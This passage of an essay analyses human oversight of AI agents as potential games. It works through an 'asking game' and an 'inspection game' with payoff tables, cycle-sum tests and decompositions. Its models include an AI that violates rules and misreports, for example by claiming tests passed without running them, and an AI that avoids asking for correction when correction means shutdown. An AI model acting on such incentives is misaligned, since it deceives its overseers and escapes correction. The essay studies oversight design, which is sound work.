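# How Close Real Human Oversight of AI Is to a Potential Game

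## Two ways a human can oversee an AI, written as games

In game theory, a potential game is one in which a single function, the potential function, tracks what each player gains by changing only their own action. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1996, and it has since become a standard tool for studying situations in which many parties act without coordination, such as drivers choosing routes through a road network. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) used a potential game to model a human supervising an AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf by running commands, sending email or making purchases. They proved that, under one further condition, if the agent gains by acting more on its own, doing so does not make the human worse off.

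Whether a kind of supervision is a potential game depends on what the human and the AI can each do and what they lose by doing it. Two small games cover many kinds of supervision. In one, the AI decides whether to ask for permission, and in the other, the human decides whether to check.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game here consists of players, a list of actions for each player, and a numerical payoff for each player at every combination of actions. Higher payoffs are better for the player. A human's payoff may combine time, money and avoided damage. An AI system's payoff need not represent a desire. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) say a model has an incentive toward a behaviour when its training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. The AI payoffs below are meant in this sense.

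Almost everything in the theory depends on the one-player deviation, in which one player switches action while everyone else keeps theirs. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by such a switch. It is pure if every player takes one definite action, and mixed if at least one player randomises, in which case players compare average payoffs. An ε-equilibrium is looser, requiring only that no player can gain more than ε by switching alone. Overman and Bayati point out that learning algorithms often reach only an ε-equilibrium.

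Two colleagues each choose, without talking, whether to work in the library or the office. If both pick the library, each gets 2. If both pick the office, each gets 1. If they pick different places, both get 0. Both choosing the library is a pure equilibrium, because a colleague who switches alone drops from 2 to 0. Both choosing the office is also a pure equilibrium, because switching alone means dropping from 1 to 0. The colleagues get the same payoff in every outcome, so when either switches alone, the change in that colleague's payoff equals the change in the common payoff. This makes the common payoff a potential function. Any switch that benefits the colleague making it also raises the potential, and such switches stop at one of the two equilibria, possibly the one with the lower payoff.

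A game can have a potential even when the players' payoffs differ. Suppose the second colleague loses 5 whenever the first is in the office, wherever the second is. When both are in the office, the first now gets 1 and the second gets −4, so their interests differ sharply. But the second colleague cannot avoid the loss by moving, so joining the first in the office still raises the second's payoff by 1, from −5 to −4, and the old potential still fits every move. A potential describes what players gain from their own moves, so it can exist even when one player does large harm to another.

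### The asking game

In Overman and Bayati's model, an already trained AI agent proposes an action, then chooses either *play* (go ahead) or *ask* (defer to the human). At the same time, the human chooses either *trust* or *oversee*. The proposed action goes ahead unless the AI asks and the human oversees, in which case the human can substitute another action or shut the system down.

So if the human picks oversee and the AI picks play, the human can do nothing. Overman and Bayati ruled out an override to represent settings where forced intervention costs too much or isn't feasible, so safety depends on the agent deferring voluntarily. They have both players move at the same time because a human can't be available for every decision in real time, and so in effect chooses a level of attention without knowing what the AI will do.

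Their game runs over many steps, but a single round, called the asking game here, is enough to show the incentives. Asking lowers the AI's payoff by a. Being asked lowers the human's payoff by q, and overseeing lowers it by c. When the human's correction replaces the AI's proposed action, the AI gains b_A and the human gains b_H. The example throughout is a coding agent about to run a clean-up script that would delete files its user still needs, with a = 1, q = 1, c = 2, b_A = 6 and b_H = 10. In each cell, the AI's payoff comes first.

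| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | (0, 0) | (0, −c) = (0, −2) |
| **AI asks** | (−a, −q) = (−1, −1) | (b_A − a, b_H − q − c) = (5, 7) |

Play/trust is an equilibrium because neither player gains by switching alone. If the AI switches to asking, it falls from 0 to −1 because nobody is reading its requests. If the human switches to overseeing, the human falls from 0 to −2 because no request arrives. Ask/oversee is also an equilibrium, since the AI would fall from 5 to 0 by playing and the human from 7 to −1 by trusting. The other two cells are unstable. At ask/trust, the AI gains 1 by playing and the human gains 8 by overseeing. At play/oversee, the AI gains 5 by asking and the human gains 2 by trusting.

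Both players do better at ask/oversee than at play/trust, but play/trust is still an equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching alone.

There is a tipping point between the two. Let r be the probability that the human oversees. Asking then brings the AI r × b_A − a on average, against 0 for playing, so the AI does better by asking when r is above a/b_A, which is 1/6 here. Overseeing lowers the human's payoff by c every time and adds b_H only when the AI asks, so the human does better by overseeing when the AI asks with probability above c/b_H, or 1/5. (The burden q drops out of this comparison because the human bears it on every request, read or unread.) If both players randomise at exactly these rates, neither can gain by switching, so this is a third, mixed equilibrium. It is fragile. If the human oversees with probability slightly above 1/6, asking becomes worthwhile for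 the AI, more asking makes overseeing worthwhile, and the players move towards ask/oversee. If the probability is slightly below 1/6, they move towards play/trust.

Either b may be negative. Suppose correction usually means shutdown, and the AI's payoff falls by 6 when it happens. Then, whatever the human does, the AI does worse by asking than by playing. Play/trust is the only remaining equilibrium, although the human would still get 7 from ask/oversee.

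The table subtracts c from the human's payoff whenever the human chooses to oversee, even if the AI never asks, as in Overman and Bayati's main construction. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps the same four actions but subtracts c only after a request. In the standing example, Tong's rule would mean that overseeing is never worse than trusting, and play/trust would remain an equilibrium only because a human who never gets a request is indifferent between the two. Tong's rule suits a person who can do other work until a request arrives, while the table's rule suits one who has to keep up with the agent's work to respond usefully.

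Coding agents give the most familiar version of the asking game. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode in which its coding agent, Claude Code, asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The user oversees by reading the request, or trusts by clicking "approve" without looking. Overseeing also burdens the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In the interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one participant described paying less attention as requests became familiar. Another said that following the agent too closely turns a beneficiary of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

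The fit is imperfect because a fixed rule triggers most of the requests in Manual mode. The AI's choice in the asking game looks more like an example from Overman and Bayati's experiments, in which a user wants an assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange but hasn't said how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. The assistant can either ask for these details or guess them.

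Permission requests are also becoming less common as the default. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would review actions in place of the user for most subscribers, and in October it extended the change to most Claude apps. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. This is a different game because the check doesn't wait for the agent to ask.

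### The inspection game

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, describes the general situation: an inspector with limited resources verifies that an inspectee keeps to rules which the inspectee has an incentive to break. Game theorists have applied the model to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. It began with arms control, when Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, analysed how to spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of events; Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, credit that memorandum with the original proposal.

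In the AI oversight game, the AI chooses to *comply* or *violate*, and the human chooses to *inspect* or *trust*. The human can inspect without the AI's consent. A coding agent would violate, for example, by reporting that tests passed when it never ran them. The AI's payoff is again listed first.

| | Human trusts | Human inspects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI complies** | (0, 0) | (0, −2) |
| **AI violates** | (4, −10) | (−6, −2) |

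Inspecting lowers the human's payoff by 2. An undetected violation lowers it by 10 and raises the AI's payoff by 4. If the human detects the violation, the AI's payoff is −6 and the human avoids the loss of 10.

The game has no pure equilibrium, because in every cell one player gains by switching. At comply/trust, the AI gains 4 by violating. At violate/trust, the human gains 8 by inspecting. At violate/inspect, the AI gains 6 by complying. At comply/inspect, the human gains 2 by dropping an inspection that finds nothing, which returns the game to comply/trust. Comply/inspect is the closest to an equilibrium. The largest gain available there is the human's 2, so it is an ε-equilibrium for any ε of 2 or more.

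The game does have a mixed equilibrium. A player will randomise only between actions with the same expected payoff, which determines the probabilities. Let x be the probability that the AI violates. Inspecting always gives the human −2 and trusting gives −10x on average, so the two are equal at x = 0.2. Let y be the probability that the human inspects. Complying gives the AI 0 and violating gives 4(1 − y) − 6y = 4 − 10y on average, so the two are equal at y = 0.4. At equilibrium, the AI violates 20% of the time, the human inspects 40% of the time, and a violation goes undetected in 12% of rounds. The human averages −2, no better than inspecting every round.

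The 20% violation rate came from the human's payoffs alone, and the 40% inspection rate from the AI's. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the odd consequence for punishment. If the AI's payoff when caught drops from −6 to −16, the violation rate stays at 20%, while the inspection rate falls from 40% to 20% because the human needs fewer checks when the penalty is harsher. The paper also shows why this result may not hold in practice. When players learn by copying more successful peers, the rates of crime and inspection circle around the mixed equilibrium without settling on it, and in finite populations chance eventually pushes them out of this cycle. In the paper's simulations, heavy penalties then do suppress crime.

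Von Stengel, building on earlier work by Michael Maschler, shows that an inspector who can commit to a randomised schedule does better than one who decides afresh each time, because the inspectee then acts legally while inspections remain. With the numbers above, a human who credibly commits to inspecting just over 40% of the time makes violation unprofitable. The human's average payoff improves from −2 to about −0.8, which is the cost of the inspections.

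The everyday counterpart is an auditor who checks a sample of invoices against receipts. A manager who reads one in five of an agent's finished reports, chosen at random, is doing the same job. The inspector can also be an AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that frontier developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems internally, including in safety evaluations.

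Agarwal and colleagues build that arrangement. A "solver" model produces an answer, and an "auditor" model decides whether to send it for closer checking. For suitable rewards, their basic game has exactly the incentives in the table above. They too find no pure equilibrium and a single mixed one, and they add that training does not generally move the models toward it. They therefore keep changing the rewards while the models learn, to hold the pair near the outcome in which the solver behaves and the auditor rarely has to request a check. With a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, the method cut hallucinations on programming benchmarks by up to 52%.

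### Why a potential would be welcome

No potential function can fit the inspection game, because it would have to rise at each of the four profitable moves and still return to its starting value after the fourth. In the asking game, at least with the payoffs used here, profitable moves end at one of the two pure equilibria. Some form of potential is therefore possible, but it takes a further test to show whether one function can match the size of every gain as well as its direction.

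Potential games are attractive because they always have a pure equilibrium. Players who each pursue their own payoff also raise the same function, so simple learning can find a stable outcome without a central coordinator. Overman and Bayati's protection for the human depends on the same structure.

Real oversight has features of both games. Agents ask about some actions, and reviewers check some of the rest. The human and the AI also seldom face the same costs, value a correction equally or know the same things. How close does such oversight come to a potential game, and how much of the promised protection remains when it falls short?

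## Tests for exact, weighted and ordinal potentials

With the payoffs used so far, profitable moves in the asking game end at an equilibrium, while those in the inspection game cycle. A game has a potential in the loosest sense if and only if its profitable moves cannot cycle. Stricter senses also depend on the size of each gain. Monderer and Shapley defined four kinds of potential in their 1996 paper.

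### Four kinds of potential

Suppose one player switches action while the others keep theirs. Let Δu be the change in that player's payoff and ΔP the change in a function P of all the players' actions. P is a potential of a given kind if the condition in the table holds for every such switch.

| Kind | Condition |
|---|---|
| Exact | Δu = ΔP |
| Weighted | Δu = w × ΔP, with one positive number w for each player |
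| Ordinal | Δu > 0 exactly when ΔP > 0 |
| Generalized ordinal | ΔP > 0 whenever Δu > 0 |

With an exact potential, a player who gains 5 by switching actions raises P by 5. A weighted potential has a separate weight w for each player, so if the AI's w is 6, the AI has to gain 6 to raise P by 1. With an ordinal potential, P rises when the player gains, falls when the player loses and stays level when the player's payoff is unchanged, but the rise or fall can be of any size. A generalized ordinal potential must also rise with every gain, but it can rise, fall or stay level when a switch leaves the player's payoff unchanged. Each kind in the table is also an example of the kinds below it.

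### One trip round the four cells

An exact potential, P, has one value in each cell, and each move changes it by the mover's gain. The changes in P cancel on any trip that returns to its starting cell, so the movers' gains must cancel too. The cycle sum, D, is the total of those gains on one trip round a two-by-two game. An exact potential exists if and only if D is zero. Both routes between opposite corners then give the same total gain, and those totals supply the values of P.

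In the asking game, a, q and c are the payoff losses from asking, being asked and overseeing, and b_A and b_H are the AI's and the human's payoff gains from a correction. The last column uses the coding agent's numbers.

| Move | Mover | Gain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| play/trust → ask/trust | AI | −a | −1 |
| ask/trust → ask/oversee | Human | b_H − c | 8 |
| ask/oversee → play/oversee | AI | a − b_A | −5 |
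| play/oversee → play/trust | Human | c | 2 |
| Whole trip | | D = b_H − b_A | 4 |

None of a, c and q affects D. The AI loses a when it starts asking and recovers it when it stops, and the human does the same with c. The burden q never enters the human's choice. The game can therefore have an exact potential even when the AI loses almost nothing by asking and the user finds every request exhausting. It has no exact potential when the two players value a correction differently. In the example, both players gain from a correction and both like ask/oversee best, but the AI gains 6 and the human 10, so D is 4 and the game has no exact potential.

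If b_A = b_H = b, the potential would be 0 at play/trust, −a at ask/trust, −c at play/oversee and b − a − c at ask/oversee.

D can also be read in terms of how each player's action changes the other's incentive. The AI's gain from asking is −1 if the human trusts and 5 if the human oversees, so oversight raises this gain by b_A = 6. The human's gain from overseeing is −2 if the AI plays and 8 if it asks, so asking raises this gain by b_H = 10. A two-by-two game has an exact potential when these two effects are equal.

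### More actions and more players

Actual overseers have more than two options. For example, a user might trust a request, skim it or read it properly. Monderer and Shapley proved that checking every square is enough to test a larger game for an exact potential. A square consists of two players and two actions for each, with everyone else's actions held fixed, and its cycle sum must be zero.

Checking squares is enough even in larger games, which have much longer round trips, because the moves in any long trip can be reordered. If two successive moves belong to different players, swapping their order replaces two sides of a square with the other two sides. When that square's cycle sum is zero, the swap doesn't change the trip's total. Repeated swaps put all of one player's moves first, then all of the next player's, and so on. Each player then moves while the others stay fixed, and finishes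 on the action they started with. Their payoff ends where it began, so each player's gains total zero, and so does the whole trip.

Even so, two players with ten actions each have 2,025 squares to check. Hino (2011), in *An improved algorithm for detecting potential games*, gave a simpler condition that reduces this number. As Sandholm (2009) explains in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, it is enough to number each player's actions in any order and check only the 81 squares made from neighbouring actions, because the larger squares are sums of these.

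The example of the user who can skim shows why this works. Suppose skimming catches half the errors that a proper reading would, so each player gets half the gain from correction, which is 3 for the AI and 5 for the human. The square with trusting and skimming and the square with skimming and reading each have a cycle sum of 2. These add up to 4, the cycle sum of the square with trusting and reading. The effort of skimming lowers the human's payoff but doesn't change these sums.

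Sandholm compares how many steps several tests take for p players with n actions each. Checking every square takes on the order of p²nᵖ⁺² steps, while Hino's version takes on the order of p²nᵖ. Building a candidate potential cell by cell and then checking it takes only about pnᵖ steps, but the computer has to store a value for every cell. Sandholm prefers Hino's method in practice because it needs less storage and preparation. All of these tests take many steps when there are many players. One human and twenty agents with two actions each make about 2.1 million cells and 110 million squares, and Hino's method doesn't reduce the number of squares because two actions are always neighbours. A computer can still check that many, but each extra agent more than doubles the number of squares.

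Sandholm's own test uses whole payoff tables. For two players, it subtracts the row average and the column average from each entry in each player's table, then adds back that table's overall average. This removes everything that depends on only one player's choice. The game has an exact potential if and only if the two resulting tables are identical. In the coding example, the AI's entries become ±1.5 and the human's ±2.5, with the signs in the same positions. The values 1.5 and 2.5 are b_A/4 and b_H/4, so the test gives the same result as the cycle sum.

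A theorem Takashi Ui published in 2000 explains why the costs cancel. A game has an exact potential when its payoffs can be split into pieces, one for each group of players, such that every member of a group receives the same piece and that piece depends only on the members' actions. With b_A = b_H = b, the asking game has a piece for the AI alone (−a if it asks), a piece for the human alone (−c if the human oversees) and a shared piece (b if both happen). Their sum is the potential given above. The burden q doesn't affect this potential because the human can't influence it. Sandholm objects that Ui's theorem gives no procedure for finding the pieces from a table of payoffs. The theorem is therefore more useful for designing a game than for testing one.

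Exact potentials are rare among games with arbitrary payoffs. A two-by-two game has eight payoffs, and it has an exact potential only if they satisfy one equation. Estimated payoffs will almost never satisfy it exactly, even when the true payoffs do.

### Weighted potentials

A weighted potential relaxes that equation by dividing each player's gains by that player's weight before adding them up. In the asking game, a and c still cancel, which leaves b_H/w_H − b_A/w_A = 0. Positive weights can satisfy this equation if and only if b_A and b_H have the same sign or are both zero. The game can therefore have a weighted potential even if the AI and the human disagree about how much a correction is worth, as long as they agree on whether it helps or hurts.

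In the coding example, weights of 6 for the AI and 10 for the human work:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | 0 | −1/5 |
| **AI asks** | −1/6 | 19/30 |

When the AI moves from play/oversee to ask/oversee, P rises by 5/6, which multiplied by the AI's weight of 6 gives its gain of 5. Moving away from play/trust lowers P by 1/6 if the AI switches to asking and by 1/5 if the human switches to overseeing. These drops equal the probabilities at which asking and overseeing become worthwhile.

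If correction usually means shutdown and b_A is −6, there is no weighted potential, because no positive weights can make −6 and 10 match.

Agreement in sign is enough for a weighted potential only in two-by-two games. In larger games, the same weights also have to work for every square. This condition fails in the earlier example of the user who can skim if a skim catches the mistakes that affect the AI's payoff, while a proper reading also catches problems that matter only to the human. Going from trusting to skimming then raises the AI's gain from correction by 6 and the human's by 5, so the weights would have to be in the ratio 6 to 5. Going from skimming to reading raises the human's gain by another 5 but leaves the AI's unchanged. No positive weights can balance those changes, so the game has no weighted potential even though both players welcome every correction.

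### Ordinal potentials

For ordinal potentials, only the direction of each gain matters. Voorneveld and Norde (1996), in *A Characterization of Ordinal Potential Games*, proved that a finite game has an ordinal potential exactly when it has no weak improvement cycle. This is a round trip on which no mover ever loses and at least one gains. (Games with uncountably many actions must also meet a condition on how the outcomes are ordered.)

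The asking game passes this test whenever a and c are positive, whatever b_A and b_H are. The AI loses a if it leaves play/trust, and the human loses c, so a weak improvement cycle can't go through that cell. The other three cells form a line, from ask/trust to ask/oversee to play/oversee. Any cycle along this line must retrace its steps, so a gain in one direction is a loss in the other, which rules out a weak improvement cycle there too.

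This covers the shutdown case too. D is 16 there, four times as large as in the coding example, but profitable moves run from ask/trust to ask/oversee to play/oversee to play/trust and end there. We can't tell from the size of D whether an ordinal potential exists.

The corresponding rule for generalized ordinal potentials is that no round trip may consist entirely of strict gains. *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* (Milchtaich, 2026) gives a short proof that also constructs the potential. Each cell's value is minus the number of moves in the longest sequence of profitable moves starting there. In the shutdown case, the values are −3, −2, −1 and 0 along the path just described. In the coding example, they are 0 at both equilibria and −1 in the other two cells. Neither game has ties, so these are also ordinal potentials.

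*Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) draws a game as a network, with an arrow for each one-player move that points to the cell the mover prefers. If there are no ties, the game has an ordinal potential exactly when the arrows never form a loop. To handle ties, *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (Lakheshar and Rezagholi, 2026) includes an arrow for every move that doesn't make the mover worse off, then looks for groups of cells that can all reach one another. The game has an ordinal potential exactly when every arrow inside such a group is a tie. This test takes time proportional to the number of cells plus the number of moves.

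The condition a > 0 is easy to overlook. A developer who wants an agent to ask more often might reward it for asking, which makes a < 0. Suppose the agent gains 1 from each request but still loses 6 when the human corrects it. If the human trusts, the agent gains 1 by asking, and the human then gains 8 by overseeing. Once the human oversees, the agent gains 5 by going back to playing, and the human then gains 2 by going back to trusting. These moves form a cycle in which each move benefits the player who makes it, so the game has no potential of any kind.

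### Charging for oversight only after a request

Under Tong's rule, the human incurs the cost c only if the AI asks. In Tong's game, the AI and the human receive the same reward, minus the costs of asking and oversight. A common reward is always an exact potential. The rule matters more when the players have separate payoffs.

The trip round the four cells then has gains of −a, b_H − c, a − b_A and 0, so D = b_H − c − b_A. The c no longer cancels, because the human's payoff doesn't change when they stop overseeing while the AI is playing. An exact potential now requires the AI's gain from a correction, b_A, to equal the human's gain minus c. Two players who value a correction equally will fail this test whenever c is positive. A weighted potential requires b_A and b_H − c to have the same sign or both be zero. The coding example still has one, because these values are 6 and 8.

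The game also has no ordinal potential when b_A exceeds a but b_H is below c. In that case the AI finds it worthwhile to ask an attentive human, but the human doesn't find the requests worth reading. Suppose the files are nearly worthless to the user, so b_H is 1, and the other numbers stay the same. Start at play/trust. The human can switch to overseeing without losing anything, since no requests are arriving. The AI then gains 5 by asking, the human gains 1 by going back to trusting, and the AI gains 1 by going back to playing. Neither player loses by any of their own moves, so this is a weak improvement cycle.

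The game still has a generalized ordinal potential, because the human's step from play/trust to play/oversee is only a tie. The potential is −3 at play/oversee, −2 at ask/oversee, −1 at ask/trust and 0 at play/trust. Players who move only when they strictly gain will stop at play/trust, but players who sometimes switch between equally good actions can keep cycling. I don't think this is a technicality, because a user with no requests to read has no reason to avoid switching.

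### The inspection game fails every test

In the inspection game, let g be the AI's gain from an undetected violation, p its loss from a detected one, h the harm an undetected violation does to the human, and k the human's loss from inspecting. In the earlier table, g = 4, p = 6, h = 10 and k = 2.

| Move | Mover | Gain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| comply/trust → violate/trust | AI | g | 4 |
| violate/trust → violate/inspect | Human | h − k | 8 |
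| violate/inspect → comply/inspect | AI | p | 6 |
| comply/inspect → comply/trust | Human | k | 2 |
| Whole trip | | D = g + p + h | 20 |

The cost of inspecting cancels, as the cost of overseeing did, but g, p and h are all positive and can't cancel one another, so the game has no exact potential. It has no weighted potential either, because dividing positive numbers by positive weights still leaves a positive total. Every step around the cycle is a strict gain, which also rules out ordinal and generalized ordinal potentials. Milchtaich's weak potential is a much weaker requirement, that some sequence of profitable moves lead from each cell to a pure equilibrium, but the inspection game fails it too because it has no pure equilibrium.

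Biggar and Shames find the same loop of four arrows in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) lists a crime deterrence game among the earlier examples of "harmonic" games, whose incentives are entirely cyclic.

If any one of the four gains becomes a loss, the loop breaks and the game has an ordinal potential. For instance, if inspecting is a greater loss to the human than the harm it prevents, the human always trusts and the AI always violates. This outcome is stable but bad for the human, and the game still has no weighted potential because g, p and h remain positive. The loop would also break if the AI lost by violating even without inspection, and comply/trust would then be stable.

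Lakheshar and Rezagholi propose a more drastic repair, replacing the players' payoffs with a common payoff that has an ordinal potential. Their algorithm gives the same value to all cells that can reach one another through moves that don't lower the mover's payoff. In the inspection game, all four cells would therefore get the same payoff, and neither player would have a reason to prefer one action to another. The method does better on random games. In simulations of 1,000 two-player games with ten actions each, learning settled in 96.6% of the altered games and 8.6% of the originals, though the average reward was slightly lower in the altered games, at 0.76 against 0.79. The comparison somewhat favours the altered games, because each original ran for only as many steps as its altered version had needed.

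### The problem of units

The coding example has no exact potential because the AI gains 6 from a correction and the human gains 10, but the units of these gains are unclear.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a player can rank all outcomes, and all gambles over outcomes, numbers can represent the ranking. As Biggar and Shames note, those numbers are fixed only up to an affine transformation, which means that anyone can choose a different zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying all the AI's payoffs by 10/6 changes its loss from asking to 1.67 and its gain from a correction to 10. The AI prefers asking when the human oversees with probability above 1.67/10, which is still 1/6, and its other choices don't change either. But D is now 0, and the game has an exact potential.

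Rescaling payoffs can also remove an exact potential without changing how anyone behaves. If both players gain 10 from a correction, restating the AI's payoffs in units a hundred times smaller changes b_A to 1,000 and D from 0 to −990.

Weighted potentials survive rescaling. If the AI's payoffs double, its weight can double too, and P stays the same. A game has a weighted potential if and only if some choice of units for each player's payoffs gives it an exact potential. Ordinal potentials survive rescaling too, because multiplying payoffs by a positive number never turns a gain into a loss.

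Watching what each player does when the other's action is certain shows which moves are gains, and that settles whether there is an ordinal potential. It doesn't show how players choose when the other's action is uncertain. In the coding example, the ordinal potential built earlier is 0 at both equilibria and −1 elsewhere. If the human oversees a quarter of the time, the AI gains 0.5 on average by asking, but the average of this potential falls by 0.5. The weighted potential correctly rises by 1/12, which is the AI's gain divided by its weight of 6.

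Players' choices under uncertainty provide more information about a game. Biggar and Shames report that two games produce the same preferences between all mixed strategies exactly when each player's gains from changing only their own strategy in one game are a fixed positive multiple of their gains in the other. A weighted potential allows the same rescaling for each player. Weighted and ordinal potentials therefore both describe behaviour, but a weighted potential is more informative. An exact potential also depends on the units chosen for each player's payoffs.

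In a two-by-two oversight game, this suggests a test that needs no common scale. The game has a weighted potential if the AI becomes more willing to ask as oversight becomes more likely, and the human becomes more willing to oversee as requests become more likely. It also has one if both players respond in the opposite direction, or if neither responds at all. The inspection game fails this test because more inspection makes the AI less willing to violate, while more violation makes the human more willing to inspect.

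Overman and Bayati use an exact potential: when one player changes its policy, the change in that player's long-run value must equal the change in the potential. They present their conditions as specifications for a designer, who can meet them by training both parties on one shared reward. When the AI and the human have separate payoffs, someone has to decide how many units of the AI's reward equal one unit of the human's welfare, because the players' choices can't determine that number.

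## Splitting a game into potential, harmonic and nonstrategic parts

The cycle sums rule out an exact potential for both the coding example and the inspection game, but they don't show how much of the players' incentives a single function could capture. Candogan and colleagues measure this by splitting any finite game into three games whose payoffs add up to the original ones. The potential part contains the incentives that one function can represent, and the harmonic part contains the incentives that form cycles. The nonstrategic part contains whatever in a player's payoff depends only on what the others do.

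### Gains as flows on a network

Like Biggar and Shames, Candogan and colleagues draw a game as a network whose nodes are the cells and whose edges are the one-player moves, but they label each edge with the size of the mover's gain. Reversing a move reverses the sign of its gain. These numbers form a flow on the network. The flow leaves out how high the payoffs are and keeps only the gain from each move, which is enough to find the equilibria.

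If a game has an exact potential, the flow on each edge is the difference between the potential's values at the two ends. Not every flow has this form, but a network version of the Helmholtz decomposition, a standard result about flows in physics, splits any flow into three parts. The first comes from differences in a function on the nodes. The second circulates around triangles, which are sets of three nodes all connected to one another. The third, the harmonic flow, circulates only around longer loops.

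A game's flow has no triangle piece. Three cells can all be one move apart only if the same player makes every move, as when a user goes from trusting to skimming to reading and back to trusting. That player ends with the payoff they started with, so their gains and losses around the triangle sum to zero. Every game's flow is therefore the sum of a potential flow and a harmonic flow.

In a harmonic flow, whatever enters a node also leaves it. For a game, this means that the gains from all the moves available at a cell, across all players, sum to zero. If one of those moves is a loss, another must be a gain. So a cell can be a pure equilibrium of a harmonic game only if every player is indifferent between all their actions there, and Candogan and colleagues prove that almost no harmonic game has such a cell. Every harmonic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, has a mixed equilibrium in which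 each player plays all their actions with equal probability.

### The formulas

Let u be one player's payoff. The average of u over that player's own actions, with the other players' actions held fixed, is the nonstrategic part, because the player can't influence it. Πu is u minus this average.

The next step is to fit a potential, φ, by least squares. The best fit minimises the sum, over all edges, of the squared difference between the mover's gain and the change in φ. At this minimum, the changes in φ over all moves out of any cell have the same total as the movers' gains. This gives one equation per cell, and together the equations determine φ up to an added constant, which does not affect the changes in φ.

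In matrix form, φ = Δ⁺(Δ₁u₁ + Δ₂u₂ + …), with one term per player. For each cell in a table of values, Δ₁ gives the sum of the differences between that cell and the cells player 1 could move to. Δ is the sum of these matrices over all players, and Δ⁺ is its pseudoinverse. Multiplying by Δ⁺ solves Δφ = Δ₁u₁ + Δ₂u₂ + … and sets the average of φ to zero.

Each player's payoff then splits as follows.

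| Part | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Nonstrategic | u − Πu |
| Potential | Πφ |
| Harmonic | Πu − Πφ |

The three rows add up to u. A game has an exact potential if and only if its harmonic part is zero.

Candogan and colleagues also count the independent numbers that describe each part. A two-by-two game has eight payoffs. Four numbers describe the nonstrategic part, three the potential part and one the harmonic part, so a single equation, D = 0, is enough to test for an exact potential. Two players with ten actions each have 200 payoffs, with 20 numbers for the nonstrategic part, 99 for the potential part and 81 for the harmonic part. Those 81 numbers match the 81 neighbouring squares in Hino's test.

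Candogan and colleagues measure the squared size of a part by squaring each player's payoffs, multiplying by the number of actions that player has, and adding everything up. The three parts are orthogonal (at right angles) under the corresponding inner product, so their squared sizes add up to that of the whole game, and removing the harmonic part gives the closest exact potential game. For the potential and harmonic parts, the squared size also equals the sum of the squared gains over all edges, which is easier to work out by hand.

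### The asking game by hand

In the coding example, the gains going once around the four cells are −1, 8, −5 and 2, which sum to 4. On a single loop, a harmonic flow must be the same on every edge, because whatever enters a cell has only one way out. The harmonic flow on each edge is therefore a quarter of the sum, or 1. Subtracting 1 from each gain leaves the potential flow.

| Move | Gain | Potential part | Harmonic part |
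|---|---|---|---|
| play/trust → ask/trust | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| ask/trust → ask/oversee | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| ask/oversee → play/oversee | −5 | −6 | 1 |
| play/oversee → play/trust | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squares | 94 | 90 | 4 |

The harmonic part makes up 4 of 94 in squared size, or about 4%. With play/trust set to 0, the fitted potential is −2 at ask/trust, 5 at ask/oversee and −1 at play/oversee. Its two local maxima, play/trust and ask/oversee, are the game's two pure equilibria.

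The formulas give the payoffs in each part, with the AI's first.

| Cell | Nonstrategic | Potential | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| play/trust | (−0.5, −1) | (1, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| ask/trust | (−0.5, 3) | (−1, −3.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| ask/oversee | (2.5, 3) | (3, 3.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| play/oversee | (2.5, −1) | (−3, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |

The harmonic column is a small game of matching pennies. The human wins 0.5 from the AI when requests and attention coincide, and loses 0.5 when they don't. In the full game, both players gain from a correction. The harmonic part, which looks like a conflict, appears only because the human gains more.

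The closest potential game gives both players the average gain from a correction, 8, but it also raises the AI's cost of asking from 1 to 2 and lowers the human's cost of overseeing from 2 to 1. Changing the costs as well as the gains spreads the misfit evenly over the four edges, for a sum of squares of 4. Changing only the gains would put a misfit of 2 on each of two edges, for a sum of 8. In the fitted game, the AI prefers asking only when the human oversees with probability above 1/4, compared with 1/6 in the original game, and the human's threshold falls from 1/5 to 1/8. The 4% harmonic share is small next to the game's largest gains, but it is enough to double the AI's cost of asking.

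For any two-by-two game, the harmonic share is D²/4 divided by the sum of the squared gains. The costs a and c cancel out of D but still affect the share through the gains. With b_A = 6 and b_H = 10, the share never exceeds 6%, whatever the values of a and c.

In a weak improvement cycle round the four cells, none of the gains is negative, so the square of their sum is at least the sum of their squares. By the formula, the harmonic share is then at least 25%. A two-by-two game with a share below 25% therefore has no such cycle, so it has an ordinal potential.

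The reverse doesn't hold. When correction usually means shutdown and b_A is −6, the gains are −1, 8, 7 and 2. The harmonic part is 4 on each edge and its share is 54%, yet profitable moves still lead to play/trust and stop. The fitted potential is 0 at play/trust and 2 at play/oversee, so the closest exact potential game has its equilibrium at play/oversee, which the human would prefer to leave in the actual game. The ordinal potential given earlier for this case correctly peaks at play/trust.

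### The inspection game by hand

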